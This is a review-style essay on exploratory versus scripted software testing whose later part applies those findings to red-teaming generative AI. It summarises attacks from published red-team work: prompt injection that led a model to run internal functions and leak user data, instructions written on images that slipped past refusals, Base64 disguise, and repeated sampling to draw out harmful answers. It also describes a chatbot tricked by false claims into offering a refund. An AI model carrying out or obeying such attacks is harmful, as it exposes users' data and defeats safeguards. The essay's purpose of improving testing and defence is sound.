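The score is high only when both shares are high. It peaked with seven testers when they had unlimited time, and with 17 testers on the same functions when they had two hours each. These numbers are based on the assumptions that missing a defect matters as much as filing a false report and that sorting out duplicates between testers takes no effort. A company that makes medical software would probably accept many more false reports to find one more defect.

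### Why test cases might lead to false reports

Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that test cases narrow testers' attention. For example, if the editor adds an extra line to every saved file, five different test cases may fail for the same reason. A tester who only checks each result against the expected one, and doesn't ask why they differ, may file five reports. The expected result may also be wrong, in which case the tester reports a defect that does not exist. Afzal and colleagues offer a similar explanation and add that exploring may help testers better understand how the program works.

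None of the three experiments tested this explanation. The published totals of false reports combine duplicates, incomprehensible reports and reports of defects that don't exist. If the explanation is right, the additional false reports should be mostly duplicates or the result of mistakes in the test cases. Researchers could check this by sorting the reports by kind and comparing them with the test cases.

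The experiments do provide evidence against several other explanations:

- **Order.** Nearly all students in the replication ran their test cases before they explored, so they may have learned to write better reports by the time they explored. But the 2007 experiment balanced the order, and its students still filed twice as many false reports with test cases.
- **Time.** Students in the replication who spent longer on their test cases tended to file more false reports. But running the test cases took only 17 per cent longer than exploring and produced 58 per cent more false reports, and in 2007 the time was the same for both.
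- **Weak testers.** In both Finnish experiments, each student used both approaches, so careless students affected both averages. Students who reported more defects with test cases also tended to file more false reports, so the problem was not confined to poor performers.
- **Grades.** The students earned marks for the number of defects they found, which may have encouraged them to report doubtful ones. This applied to both approaches, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

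Afzal and colleagues also mention that exploratory testing could produce more false reports than scripted testing, because a tester exploring under time pressure may have no time to look up the correct behaviour. They did not analyse this, but if it happened in the jEdit experiments, it did not happen often enough to give exploratory testing the higher average.

Testers who receive test cases from someone else might file even more false reports than these participants, because they have to guess what the writer meant. But they might file fewer if an experienced writer has checked the expected results and removed overlapping tests.

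## What the tester's knowledge and skill contribute

When Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the jEdit experiment, students found an average of 0.59 more defects with test cases than by exploring. The standard deviation among students using the same approach was more than two defects, so results varied far more between students than between approaches. Supporters of exploratory testing often say it works because it lets good testers use what they know. If so, its results should depend heavily on the tester, and experiments with students may miss much of its value.

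### How professionals recognise failures

In *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012) observed eight professionals testing their own companies' products. They recorded 12 sessions of one to two and a half hours each. One camera filmed the screen and another filmed the tester, who thought aloud while a researcher sat alongside. The products included programs for designing buildings and managing electricity networks. Only three of the eight worked mainly in testing or quality assurance. The rest were experts in the product or its field, and several worked in customer support.

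They found 88 different failures. The researchers sorted these by the kind of knowledge that contributed most to recognising them.

| Kind of knowledge | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The users' domain: their work, needs and field | 20 | A view of nested data closes up whenever the user changes the sorting order. The tester knows that this will distract users and that mistakes in the data are costly to fix. |
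| The system: its features and how they interact | 41 | Two windows show the same measurement. The tester knows that a change in one should appear in the other, but it doesn't. |
| Software in general | 27 | An error message appears, or a label runs off the edge of a button. |

The numbers for the last two kinds are calculated from percentages in Itkonen's dissertation. The first example comes from the recordings. The other two are invented, but they match his finding that testers mostly used knowledge of the system to recognise inconsistent states, and used general knowledge to recognise error messages and layout problems.

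Testers often used domain knowledge to find problems in features that worked as their programmers had intended. One tester found that a copying function left out an item's longest attribute. Users typically wanted to change that attribute only slightly in the copy, so leaving it out made the function much less useful. Another saw that a long report buried the most important data in the middle.

A test case could cover such problems if its writer knew enough about the users. But Itkonen and colleagues say that practitioners find this kind of knowledge hard to describe, though they can apply it when they use the program for a realistic task. Exploring plausibly has an advantage here, because the tester doesn't have to put the knowledge into words beforehand.

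The testers also used their knowledge to choose tests. Some acted out a customer's typical work, and others looked for problems that customers had already reported. Testers found about a fifth of the failures outside what they were examining at the time. No expected result would have covered these failures, although a person following a script might also have noticed some of them.

Domain failures were mostly easy to trigger. Four-fifths were visible at once or needed only one condition, compared with fewer than half of the failures that testers recognised through knowledge of the system. Itkonen suggests that exploratory testing could therefore work well even with less experienced testers. That may be true of people with little experience of testing, but a tester who doesn't know the users' work could trigger the copying problem and not recognise it as a failure.

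The recordings show how good testers recognise failures, but not how many failures other people would have missed. The managers had recommended the eight testers for their high performance, and the study had no comparison group. Researchers could show the same recordings to people who don't know the field and count how many of the 20 domain failures they notice.

The study also did not measure how many failures the professionals overlooked. In an older experiment by Basili and Selby, people recognised only 70 per cent of the failures they could have observed. A tester may therefore choose a good test, see the wrong result and not recognise it as a failure.

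### Evidence from experiments on expertise

Galletta and colleagues tested the effect of knowledge more directly in an experiment that compared how well experts and novices, in accounting and in spreadsheet use, found errors in spreadsheets. According to Itkonen and colleagues, both kinds of expertise helped, but people who had both did far better than everyone else. This supports the idea that knowledge of the field and knowledge of the system complement each other, though finding errors in a spreadsheet is only one part of testing a program.

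Experience was less of an advantage in a test-design experiment by Poon and colleagues, who asked people to identify the categories of input that a set of tests should cover. Experienced participants missed fewer categories but made more mistakes of certain other kinds, and experience helped less as the program became more complex. Checklists reduced every type of mistake. The researchers concluded that experience in software development can't replace a systematic method.

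Skilled exploration may include such methods. In an earlier field study, Itkonen and his colleagues observed 11 practitioners and identified 22 testing practices. Several resembled textbook techniques, such as trying values at the limits of what a program should accept. The practitioners applied these less systematically than textbooks recommend, choosing values as they tested instead of listing them beforehand.

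### The objection that novices can't explore

Bolton argued that the 2007 experiment could reveal little about exploratory testing because its participants were novices. Of the 79 students, 63 had no testing experience and another eight had only a year. On DevelopSense, he compared them to novice jugglers, who would probably drop about as many balls as knives. Similar results for the two approaches might mean only that the students were equally poor at both.

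He also objected that the paper mentioned no specific training in exploration. He believes even a short training session can greatly improve exploratory testing, and he bases this on his own experience, James Bach's and reports from their clients. A reader replied that computing students are very different from people off the street, because the students know how programs should work.

Itkonen and Mäntylä report that students in the replication attended a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing and studied the subject on their own, the same training as in 2007. They also had nearly four hours of lectures on test design, which they could apply in both approaches. But a lecture gives little practice, and Bolton could reasonably say that nobody learns a skill like exploratory testing from one.

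In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, students and professionals tested the same version of jEdit for 90 minutes, so their results can be compared. The averages in this table are the published totals divided by the number of people.

| | Students | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Average testing experience | 0.3 years | 4.0 years |
| People who explored | 23 | 12 |
| Defects per person, exploring: median | 6 | 9 |
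| Defects per person, exploring: average | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| People who used test cases | 23 | 12 |
| Defects per person, with test cases: median | 1 | 2.5 |
| Defects per person, with test cases: average | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Practitioners did better than students with both approaches, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 for exploring and 0.15 for test cases). With only 12 practitioners in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. For exploring, the effect size means that a randomly chosen practitioner would beat a randomly chosen student about 69 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win. The paper calls this effect small, but it is medium on the scale the paper cites.

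The results give little support to the idea that experience matters more in exploratory testing than in scripted testing. Practitioners found about a third more defects than students when exploring and about 80 per cent more when using test cases. The absolute gap was larger for exploring, at 2.5 defects compared with 1.2. These figures are too uncertain to show which approach benefits more from experience.

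Experience may have helped testers find the worst defects. The 12 practitioners who explored made 15 discoveries of critical defects, while the 23 students made eight. But severe and critical defects together made up about 45 per cent of discoveries in both groups, and the overall difference in severity was not statistically significant. The two groups' shares of hard-to-trigger defects were also similar.

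Afzal and colleagues suggest that the students and practitioners performed similarly because both knew text editors well. The students were also among the better ones on their course, and the practitioners might have used their experience more if they had had more time. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of testing experience, since the two groups had roughly equal knowledge of the domain. A structural engineer might have a much greater advantage over a student when testing a program for designing bridges.

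The comparison weakens Bolton's objection but does not refute it. Professionals explored somewhat better than students, but students still found many defects, and both groups found far more by exploring than by writing and running test cases in the same 90 minutes. However, four years of testing is not the same as training in exploration, and professionals can have little practice at exploring, as those in the Polish experiment did. Researchers could test the objection more directly by training a random half of a group of testers in exploration and then having everyone use both approaches.

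The students' lack of skill could also have made scripted testing look worse than it is. They wrote their own test cases, and Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that inexperience probably lowered the quality of both the test cases and the exploratory testing. A comparison between experts might favour either approach.

### Hours, ability and the number of defects

If skill matters more than time in exploratory testing, the hours a tester spends should be a poor predictor of how many defects they find. The replication's results fit this. The correlation between hours and defects was 0.45 when testers ran test cases and 0.03 when they explored, so differences in hours accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in defects with test cases (0.45 squared) and almost none with exploration.

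Skill did not necessarily account for the rest. Luck and motivation also affect how many defects a student finds, and the students estimated their own hours. With only 51 students, the result is compatible with a true correlation for exploratory testing anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.30.

Extra hours of exploring may also help each person even though the correlation across people is close to zero. Suppose one student finds three defects an hour and stops after two hours, while another finds one an hour and stops after six. Both find six defects, so comparing them shows no link between time and success, even though each finds more defects with every hour.

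For scripted testing, the higher correlation may partly reflect preparation. A student who has written more test cases needs longer to run them and may also find more defects. The number of test cases, rather than the extra time, would then explain some of the additional defects.

In the replication, Itkonen and Mäntylä found that students who reported many defects when exploring also tended to report many when testing with their own test cases. This could reflect general testing skill, diligence or a willingness to report doubtful behaviour. Whatever the cause, it suggests that much of what makes someone good at one approach also makes them good at the other.

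### Combining people and combining techniques

Testers can get different results even when they use the same technique. Afzal and colleagues list three possible reasons: testers may carry out the same written test differently, recognise different failures, or design different tests. A script removes some of these differences only if somebody else wrote it, and one tester may still notice a problem that another misses.

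This helps explain why the review by Juristo and colleagues favoured combining people over combining techniques. In 2012 they published eight experiments of their own with students, comparing two ways of designing tests and a method of reading code. Itkonen and Mäntylä report that the results were again better when different people applied the same technique than when one person applied several.

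The finding suggests that a manager with two testers and two techniques would probably find more defects by having both people test the program than by having one person test it twice, once with each technique. The manager can still give the testers different techniques, though this added little in the older experiment on small programs.

The finding may not apply to every pair, because two people with the same background may overlook the same problems. The spreadsheet experiment and the field study suggest pairing someone who knows the users' work with someone who knows the system, but the experiments on combining people did not test this. Those experiments also compared specific techniques, so they do not directly show whether adding a second explorer is more useful than adding scripted tests.

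### What practitioners think makes exploration succeed

*The use of exploratory software testing in SCRUM* (Neri, 2023) reviews 15 studies to find what helps exploratory testing succeed in industry. It mentions eight factors but names only seven: experience, domain knowledge, system knowledge, software engineering knowledge, personality, the use of tools and the right level of exploration. The first five concern the tester, and three of those match the kinds of knowledge in the field study. However, Neri draws on work by the same researchers, so the match is not independent confirmation.

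Much of the evidence on success factors consists of practitioners' opinions. Neri describes how Mårtensson and colleagues, researching large projects, interviewed 20 people and then discussed the findings in workshops with several companies. Such interviews can identify factors that an experiment might overlook, but they can't show how many more defects a tester with a particular strength would find. Neri planned to measure this in experiments and to examine whether one factor can make up for another, for example whether a more detailed charter can help an inexperienced tester.

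Practitioners also disagree with Bolton about training. In a survey by Merkel and Kanij, described by Itkonen and colleagues, testers said that experience of testing and of the domain affected performance and that individual traits mattered a great deal, but they did not consider training or certification in testing important. They may have been thinking of courses quite unlike Bolton's, and people's opinions of training are weak evidence of its effect. The evidence on personality is also limited. One experiment suggested that extroverts might be better at exploratory testing.

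People with many kinds of knowledge contribute to testing. Itkonen and two colleagues analysed 4,923 defect reports from three software companies. Specialised testers filed only 10 per cent of them, while customers filed 18 per cent and developers and managers filed 17 per cent each. One company had no specialised testers, and the figures don't account for how long each group spent testing, so they can't be used to rank the groups by skill. The companies were most likely to fix defects reported by developers and least likely to fix those reported by specialised testers.

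Tools can also change how novices explore. Coppola, Fulcini and colleagues (2024), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Gamified Exploratory GUI Testing*, had 144 participants test web applications with an ordinary tool or a version with game features, including a score, a leaderboard and a bar showing how many of a page's buttons, links and other controls the tester had used. The game features improved coverage, although the overall results were mixed. The experiment did not compare skilled and unskilled testers, but it suggests that novices may leave parts of a program untested partly because nothing shows them what they have missed.

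## Which findings plausibly apply to generative models

The experiments that compared exploratory and scripted testing used text editors, phone software and television apps. Applying their results to generative models takes an argument by analogy:

1. In ordinary software, people who explored found several times as many defects per hour as people who had to write test cases first.
2. Probing a generative model resembles that work in the respects that produced this result.
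3. People who explore a model should therefore also find more failures per hour than people who first write out their prompts and the answers they expect.

The argument depends on its second step. Models and text editors are alike in many ways that make no difference here, such as accepting typed text. Five respects do make a difference:

| Respect | Why it matters in ordinary software |
|---|---|
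| Results guide the next test | Otherwise exploring would only mean running tests that nobody has written down. |
| Testers differ in what they notice | A second tester finds defects that the first one missed. |
| People can count failures and judge them | Otherwise nobody could say which approach found more. |
| Tests are costly to write | Nearly all of exploring's lead per hour came from the time that others spent writing test cases. |
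| The system does not adapt to its tests | Otherwise a program could pass its tests and still fail its users. |

How much time exploring should save depends on how long tests take to write. If prompts take almost no time to write, exploring may lose most of its advantage, even if probing a model closely resembles testing an editor. Programs can now write thousands of prompts, models may answer the same prompt differently each time, and some models may recognise a test, so the last three respects are all uncertain. There is better evidence that results guide the next prompt and that testers notice different things.

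### Prompts that depend on earlier answers

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an attack that nobody could have scripted in advance, because its second step required function names that the first step revealed. Microsoft's red team first used prompts in languages with little training data to learn which internal functions an application contained. It then hid instructions in material that the model would read, which led the model to write a script that ran those functions. Running the script gave the team private user data.

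In another case, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. A tester with a fixed list of typed prompts would have recorded mostly refusals. Results can also save a tester work. Large models can often read Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker may use it to disguise a request. If a tester finds that a small model can't read Base64, they can skip all such attacks.

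When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, Ahmad and colleagues report, it often gives outside testers open-ended instructions. For more structured work, it may specify the subjects, the kinds of misuse to consider and the form of the results. Testers also have more room to explore in an ordinary chat window than in a data-labelling tool that leads them through set tasks. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Few people writing a scripted test would have thought to list "answers in its own voice" as an expected result.

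Some questions call for fixed prompts. Microsoft's team tested whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes by writing prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without stating their gender. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. If the testers had changed the wording after every interesting picture, they could not have calculated how often the generator drew the secretary as a woman.

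Students who build applications around language models also adapt their prompts as they go. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 individual reports from a university course in which 21 teams made products such as meal planners and digital wardrobes. Exploratory testing with a charter or a set of goals was the most common approach, followed by unplanned ad hoc testing. A smaller group of teams used test cases. Most teams combined several methods.

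This ranking shows what the students did, but not how effective it was, because Magalhaes and colleagues did not compare how many defects each approach revealed. The course had taught both exploratory and scripted testing, and testing counted towards the grade, so the students may have described their work in terms they had just learned. They may also have explored because it took less preparation. In the jEdit experiments, students were poor judges of which approach had found more defects.

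The students sometimes explored to improve the system under test rather than to find failures. One wrote that the team explored "to try to find the prompt that worked the best", and in such an application the prompt is part of the product. Still, the reports show that people naturally use each answer from a language model to decide what to ask next. In this respect the analogy holds for most probing by hand, though not for measurements such as Microsoft's count of secretaries.

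### What different testers notice

Professionals in the field study by Itkonen and colleagues recognised many failures because they knew the users' work. People who probe models need such knowledge too. Microsoft's team finds that a language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech but is less reliable on medicine or cybersecurity. In several projects the team had to ask specialists about answers that neither it nor a model could assess. OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Someone without scientific training might not notice that a protocol was faulty.

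Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because people will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. They choose testers who differ in profession, education, age, gender, location and language, and vary the mix by product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to subjects such as natural science and cybersecurity. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

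A more varied team does not always find more problems. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models had safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Microsoft cautions that this may not hold for languages with less training data, and that people in other cultures may disagree about what is harmful.

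*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises and found that different kinds of team investigated different risks. Members of the public, who typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, mostly stayed with risks where they could quickly get a harmful answer. Specialists looked at other risks in more detail, but they also had much more time, and two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, so the difference may have had little to do with expertise. None of the six gave a large group of ordinary people both open instructions and plenty of time, which would have helped to separate the effect of time from that of expertise.

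These accounts make it very plausible that several testers will find more failures in a model than one, as they do in ordinary software, but they don't show how many more. A company could find out from its red-teaming records by adding one tester's results at a time and counting the distinct problems, as Mäntylä and Itkonen did for jEdit. If the tenth tester still added many new problems, the company would have a good reason to recruit an eleventh.

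### A charter for a customer-service chatbot

If probing a model is a form of exploration, the methods for managing exploratory sessions may be useful too. Suppose a shop that sells headphones wants to test a chatbot before customers use it. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts the risks of such features into six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, changes in behaviour after an update, and deliberate misuse. The shop could write one or more charters for each. A charter about factual errors might look like this:

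| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mission | Find out how the chatbot could mislead customers about returns and refunds. |
| Reason | Customers will act on its answers, and the shop may have to honour a promise it never meant to make. |
| System | The chatbot on the test website, with the model version and settings planned for release. Use the three invented customer accounts. |
| Leave out | Deliveries and attempts to obtain other customers' data, which have their own charters. |
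| Source of right answers | The current returns policy. If it is unclear, ask the head of customer service. |
| The chatbot must never | Promise a refund that the policy rules out, or say it has issued a refund when it has not. |
| Known problem | An earlier version confused the 30-day return period with the two-year guarantee. |
| Ideas | Gifts, opened boxes, sale items, angry customers, customers who misquote the policy. |
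| Time | 90 minutes, then a debriefing. |

Suppose the policy allows returns only of unopened headphones. A tester asks whether she can return an opened pair, and the chatbot correctly says no. She then falsely claims that a shop assistant promised her an exception, and the chatbot apologises and offers a refund. She spends the next twenty minutes probing this weakness with similar claims about an email, a manager and an earlier chat. A script based on the policy might have included only one question about opened boxes, which the chatbot would have passed. The tester didn't have to foresee the weakness to find it, although an experienced script writer could have thought of the false promise.

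Testers can keep notes more easily when testing a chatbot than when testing ordinary software. Students who explored jEdit complained that logging interrupted their work, whereas a chatbot can save the whole conversation automatically. The tester only has to add what the transcript leaves out, such as why she tried something and why she thinks an answer is wrong. She should also record the model version and settings, because a supplier may update the model even when the shop hasn't changed its own software. Even with an exact transcript, a colleague may not be able to reproduce the failure, since the same words can lead to a different answer.

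OpenAI's testers usually submit the conversation, the type of problem, a risk rating and their reasons for the rating. These are much of what a session sheet contains. To know its coverage, a team would also need a record of how testers spent their time and what they tried without finding a problem.

Debriefings may matter even more for models than for ordinary programs. A lead and a tester can usually tell whether an editor saved a file correctly, but after OpenAI's exercises, staff must decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. Debriefings are also a chance to ask how testers are coping. Microsoft's testers may read a lot of disturbing material, and the company says they need to be able to stop and to get mental health support.

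Charters, notes and debriefings therefore transfer well to generative models as ways to organise testing. It is not known whether they help people find more failures, either in these models or in ordinary software.

### How much a charter should specify

Instructions to testers can be too vague or too narrow. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues say that open instructions avoid steering testers towards particular problems, but that too little guidance can make the results less relevant to real use. *STAR* (2024) describes a compromise in which a program fills in a template to give each tester a specific task. This lets organisers direct testers towards chosen risks at no extra cost. The method also matches testers to tasks by expertise and demographic group.

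*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how specific instructions should be, from an experiment in which a language model rather than people did the testing. The researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and adapted each to three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific named instructions for making a particular poison. The language model followed each version to write 100 attacks and revised them in response to the answers. The researchers used the attacks on five models, for a total of 22,500, and another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

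| Kind of harm | Broad category | Narrower category | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Attacks from specific instructions succeeded less often than those from broad instructions for two kinds of harm and slightly more often for the third, so the experiment supports no general rule about how detailed instructions should be. Against one of the target models, 13.9 per cent of attacks from broad instructions about physical harm succeeded, compared with only about 5 per cent of those from the more specific versions, perhaps because explicit requests triggered its safeguards.

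Instructions with examples led to more successful attacks than those without (21.7 per cent against 14.4), and instructions that defined the harm led to fewer (15.1 per cent against 18.7). These two results are less secure because the presence of examples or definitions was fixed for each of the five original texts, so some other feature of the texts may explain the differences. The researchers suggest that a definition may trigger a refusal. If the attacking model is the one that refuses, the finding would not apply to people.

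The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different problems they revealed. A broad charter might produce fewer successes but a greater variety, which is what the Swedish focus groups expected of freer testing. Until someone measures this with human testers, a testing team should probably write some broad charters and some narrow ones. The most important result for charters may be the effect of the kind of harm named in the instructions. After allowing for other differences, Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing it typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). If testers find few failures, it may therefore be because of what the organisers asked them to look for.

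### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt that red teaming is a well-defined method. Feffer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 104 research papers in addition to the six exercises and found no agreement on the purpose of red teaming, how to carry it out or how to tell whether it has succeeded. They argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people more than it protects them. All six exercises revealed problematic behaviour, but none led a company to withhold its model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the company had dealt with the problems.

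None of the six reports gave the total hours spent either. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the software findings, because they can't calculate failures per hour.

Better charters would answer part of this criticism. The survey ends with questions for organisers, including what they are testing, which threat they have in mind, what would count as success, what instructions testers receive and how much time and money the work takes. A good charter and session sheet would answer most of these questions, but they would not make anyone fix the problems testers find. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks its findings, ranks them by risk and checks the fixes. That is a strong argument for following up the results, but it applies equally to scripted tests, so it doesn't favour either approach.

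The same paper recommends borrowing methods from cybersecurity but acknowledges that they may not transfer, because AI systems behave probabilistically and operate in complicated social settings. Methods from software testing may not transfer for the same reasons. A session with one tester may show that the shop's chatbot gives in to false claims, but it can't show whether the staff will stop checking refunds once they trust the chatbot.

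The behaviour of the hurried members of the public also shows a drawback of adaptive testing itself. A tester who follows up successes may stay with one easy weakness and leave the rest of the system untested. The jEdit experiments discouraged this by not counting repeated reports of a defect, but an exercise that rewards every harmful answer encourages it. A test lead could counter this by closing a topic at the debriefing and issuing a charter for another.

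Feffer and colleagues, who criticise red teaming, acknowledge that in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to include exploration among a company's tests, but it is weak evidence about efficiency, because nobody gave the other methods the same time and money.

### The nearest thing to a controlled comparison

Several recent authors use the vocabulary of exploratory testing without comparing it with anything. Testers interviewed for *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025) described refining their prompts in a cycle much like exploratory or regression testing, but they were using the model to test other software. Zhou proposes an exploration stage, in which people or programs search for prompts that break a system's rules, and a consolidation stage, in which the team turns successful prompts into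 regression tests. OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3, using prompts from open-ended testing as the starting point for automated checks. This division of labour is sensible, as it is for ordinary software, but its benefit has not been measured in these examples.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, come closer to a test of the analogy. Their system at Microsoft Research uses one model to write prompts, a second as the system under test and a third to judge the answers. It keeps a record of how many tests *n* and failures *f* each of 12 risk categories has had. After an initial scan, it usually chooses the next category by drawing a random number for each from the distribution

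Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1),

and testing the category with the highest number. The average draw is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A category with six failures in ten tests averages 0.58, one with no failures in ten tests averages 0.08, and an untested one averages 0.5. The system therefore tends to return to known weaknesses but also tries areas it knows little about, as a good explorer would.

The researchers compared this method with sending stored benchmark prompts unchanged. The adaptive method produced a higher failure rate in every model that had results for both. In one part of the study, seven models each wrote prompts for the same target, Kimi K2.6, and seven each judged the answers. Failure rates across the 49 combinations ranged from 8.1 to 77 per cent, compared with at most 5.5 per cent for the stored prompts.

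The choice of prompt writer accounted for 73.9 per cent of the variation between combinations, and the choice of judge for only 5.6 per cent. So programs that probe models differ greatly in how much they find, as human testers do. Much of the difference comes from one model, GPT-5.5, which averaged 57.8 per cent, while the other six averaged between 12.7 and 25.8. The figures don't show whether different prompt writers found different problems.

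The comparison favours adaptive probing but does not isolate the benefit of feedback. The stored prompts were old and general, while a capable model wrote most of the adaptive ones afresh. To measure the effect of feedback alone, the researchers could have had the same model write equally many new prompts without seeing any answers. They also counted failures rather than distinct defects. The system is meant to vary its prompts but also to return to whatever has worked. In tests of models that use tools, it concentrated much of its search on a single weakness involving malicious tools. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates describe what the search discovers, not how often failures occur in real use.

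No experiment from 2025 or 2026 has turned up in which people probe a model both with and without scripts, as students did with jEdit, though one may exist. The jEdit design would not be hard to copy. Sixty customer-service workers could test the same version of the shop's chatbot, randomly assigned either to explore from a charter or to write prompts and expected answers first. A third group, which the jEdit experiments lacked, could run prompts written by someone else. The researchers would record all the hours, including those spent writing, and have people who don't know which group found each failure sort the failures into distinct problems. The sorters would need rules for deciding when two bad answers show the same problem and how to treat a bad answer that appears only once in twenty attempts.

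## Counting failures when a model answers differently each time

The jEdit researchers could count defects because a command that crashed the editor once would normally crash it again, and nearly everyone agrees that a crash is a defect. Zhou points out that machine-learning systems may produce different outputs from the same input, and that their correct behaviour often has no single expected value. Anyone who counts a model's failures must therefore decide how many times to run each prompt, when two failures show the same defect, and who judges whether an output is wrong.

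### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose a prompt leads to a bad answer with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no bad answer in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Chance of failure per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that a single run shows nothing wrong |
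|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 10% | 29 | 90% |
| 1% | 299 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.9% |

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failure in 300 runs can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. A prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300, yet customers who sent it a million times a day would see about 100 failures a day. The formula applies only if every run uses the same model version and settings and starts a fresh conversation.

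In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much answers vary by sending 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each. The runs used different random seeds and four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word). Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label.

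Setting the temperature to 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, reduced the variation but did not remove it. At that setting, 5 to 12 per cent of requests still received more than one label over five runs. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text in all five runs for only 17.6 per cent of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. However, a majority label is a poor guide to rare failures, because a model that complies once in five runs is counted as refusing.

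Running each request more times reveals much more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran 313 undisguised harmful requests 10,000 times each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one run | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
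| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The settings also differed, because the single runs always chose the most likely next word and the repeated runs used temperature 1. The number of runs affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 runs per request it had given them to more.

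Running every prompt 10,000 times is impractical, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They alter the model's internal activity to make bad answers more common, then weight each bad answer to correct for the change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are bad, and the change made each one 1,000 times as likely. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.2 in 1,000, or 0.02 per cent. The method matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a shop that rents a chatbot does not have that access.

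Comparisons become meaningless if one side gets more tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two ways to get around a model's refusals, with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The first method had in effect 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the second had a single try. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An explorer who may resend a prompt as often as they like could likewise beat a script that runs once, even if the explorer's ideas are no better.

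### Many prompts or many runs

Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts and can do at most 1,000 runs. Ten of the prompts fail 10 per cent of the time, and the others never fail.

| Plan | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts, once each | 65% |
| 100 random prompts, ten times each | 49% |
| 10 random prompts, 100 times each | 10% |

Each plan produces one bad answer on average, but repeating prompts concentrates the bad answers on a few of them. The team then more often sees either several bad answers or none, so trying more prompts is better for discovering failures.

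This assumes that the prompts already exist. Suppose instead that writing a prompt takes four minutes, running it and judging the answer takes one, and 1 per cent of new prompts fail 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 minutes, the team could write 200 prompts and run each once, with an 18 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Writing 83 prompts and running each eight times would raise the chance to 38 per cent. Repeated runs make more sense when prompts take longer to write.

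Advice on estimating a model's average performance also favours breadth. For a fixed number of queries, *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends using a few phrasings of each question (at least three) and as many questions as the limit allows. It advises against running every phrasing repeatedly, since random variation between answers averages out over many questions.

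A tester who has seen a failure needs to run the prompt repeatedly to learn how common the failure is or whether a fix has worked. A prompt that fails 10 per cent of the time will pass a single regression test nine times out of ten even without a fix. After 29 runs without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is now below 10 per cent. Smaller improvements take many more runs to confirm. A team would need about 435 runs on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

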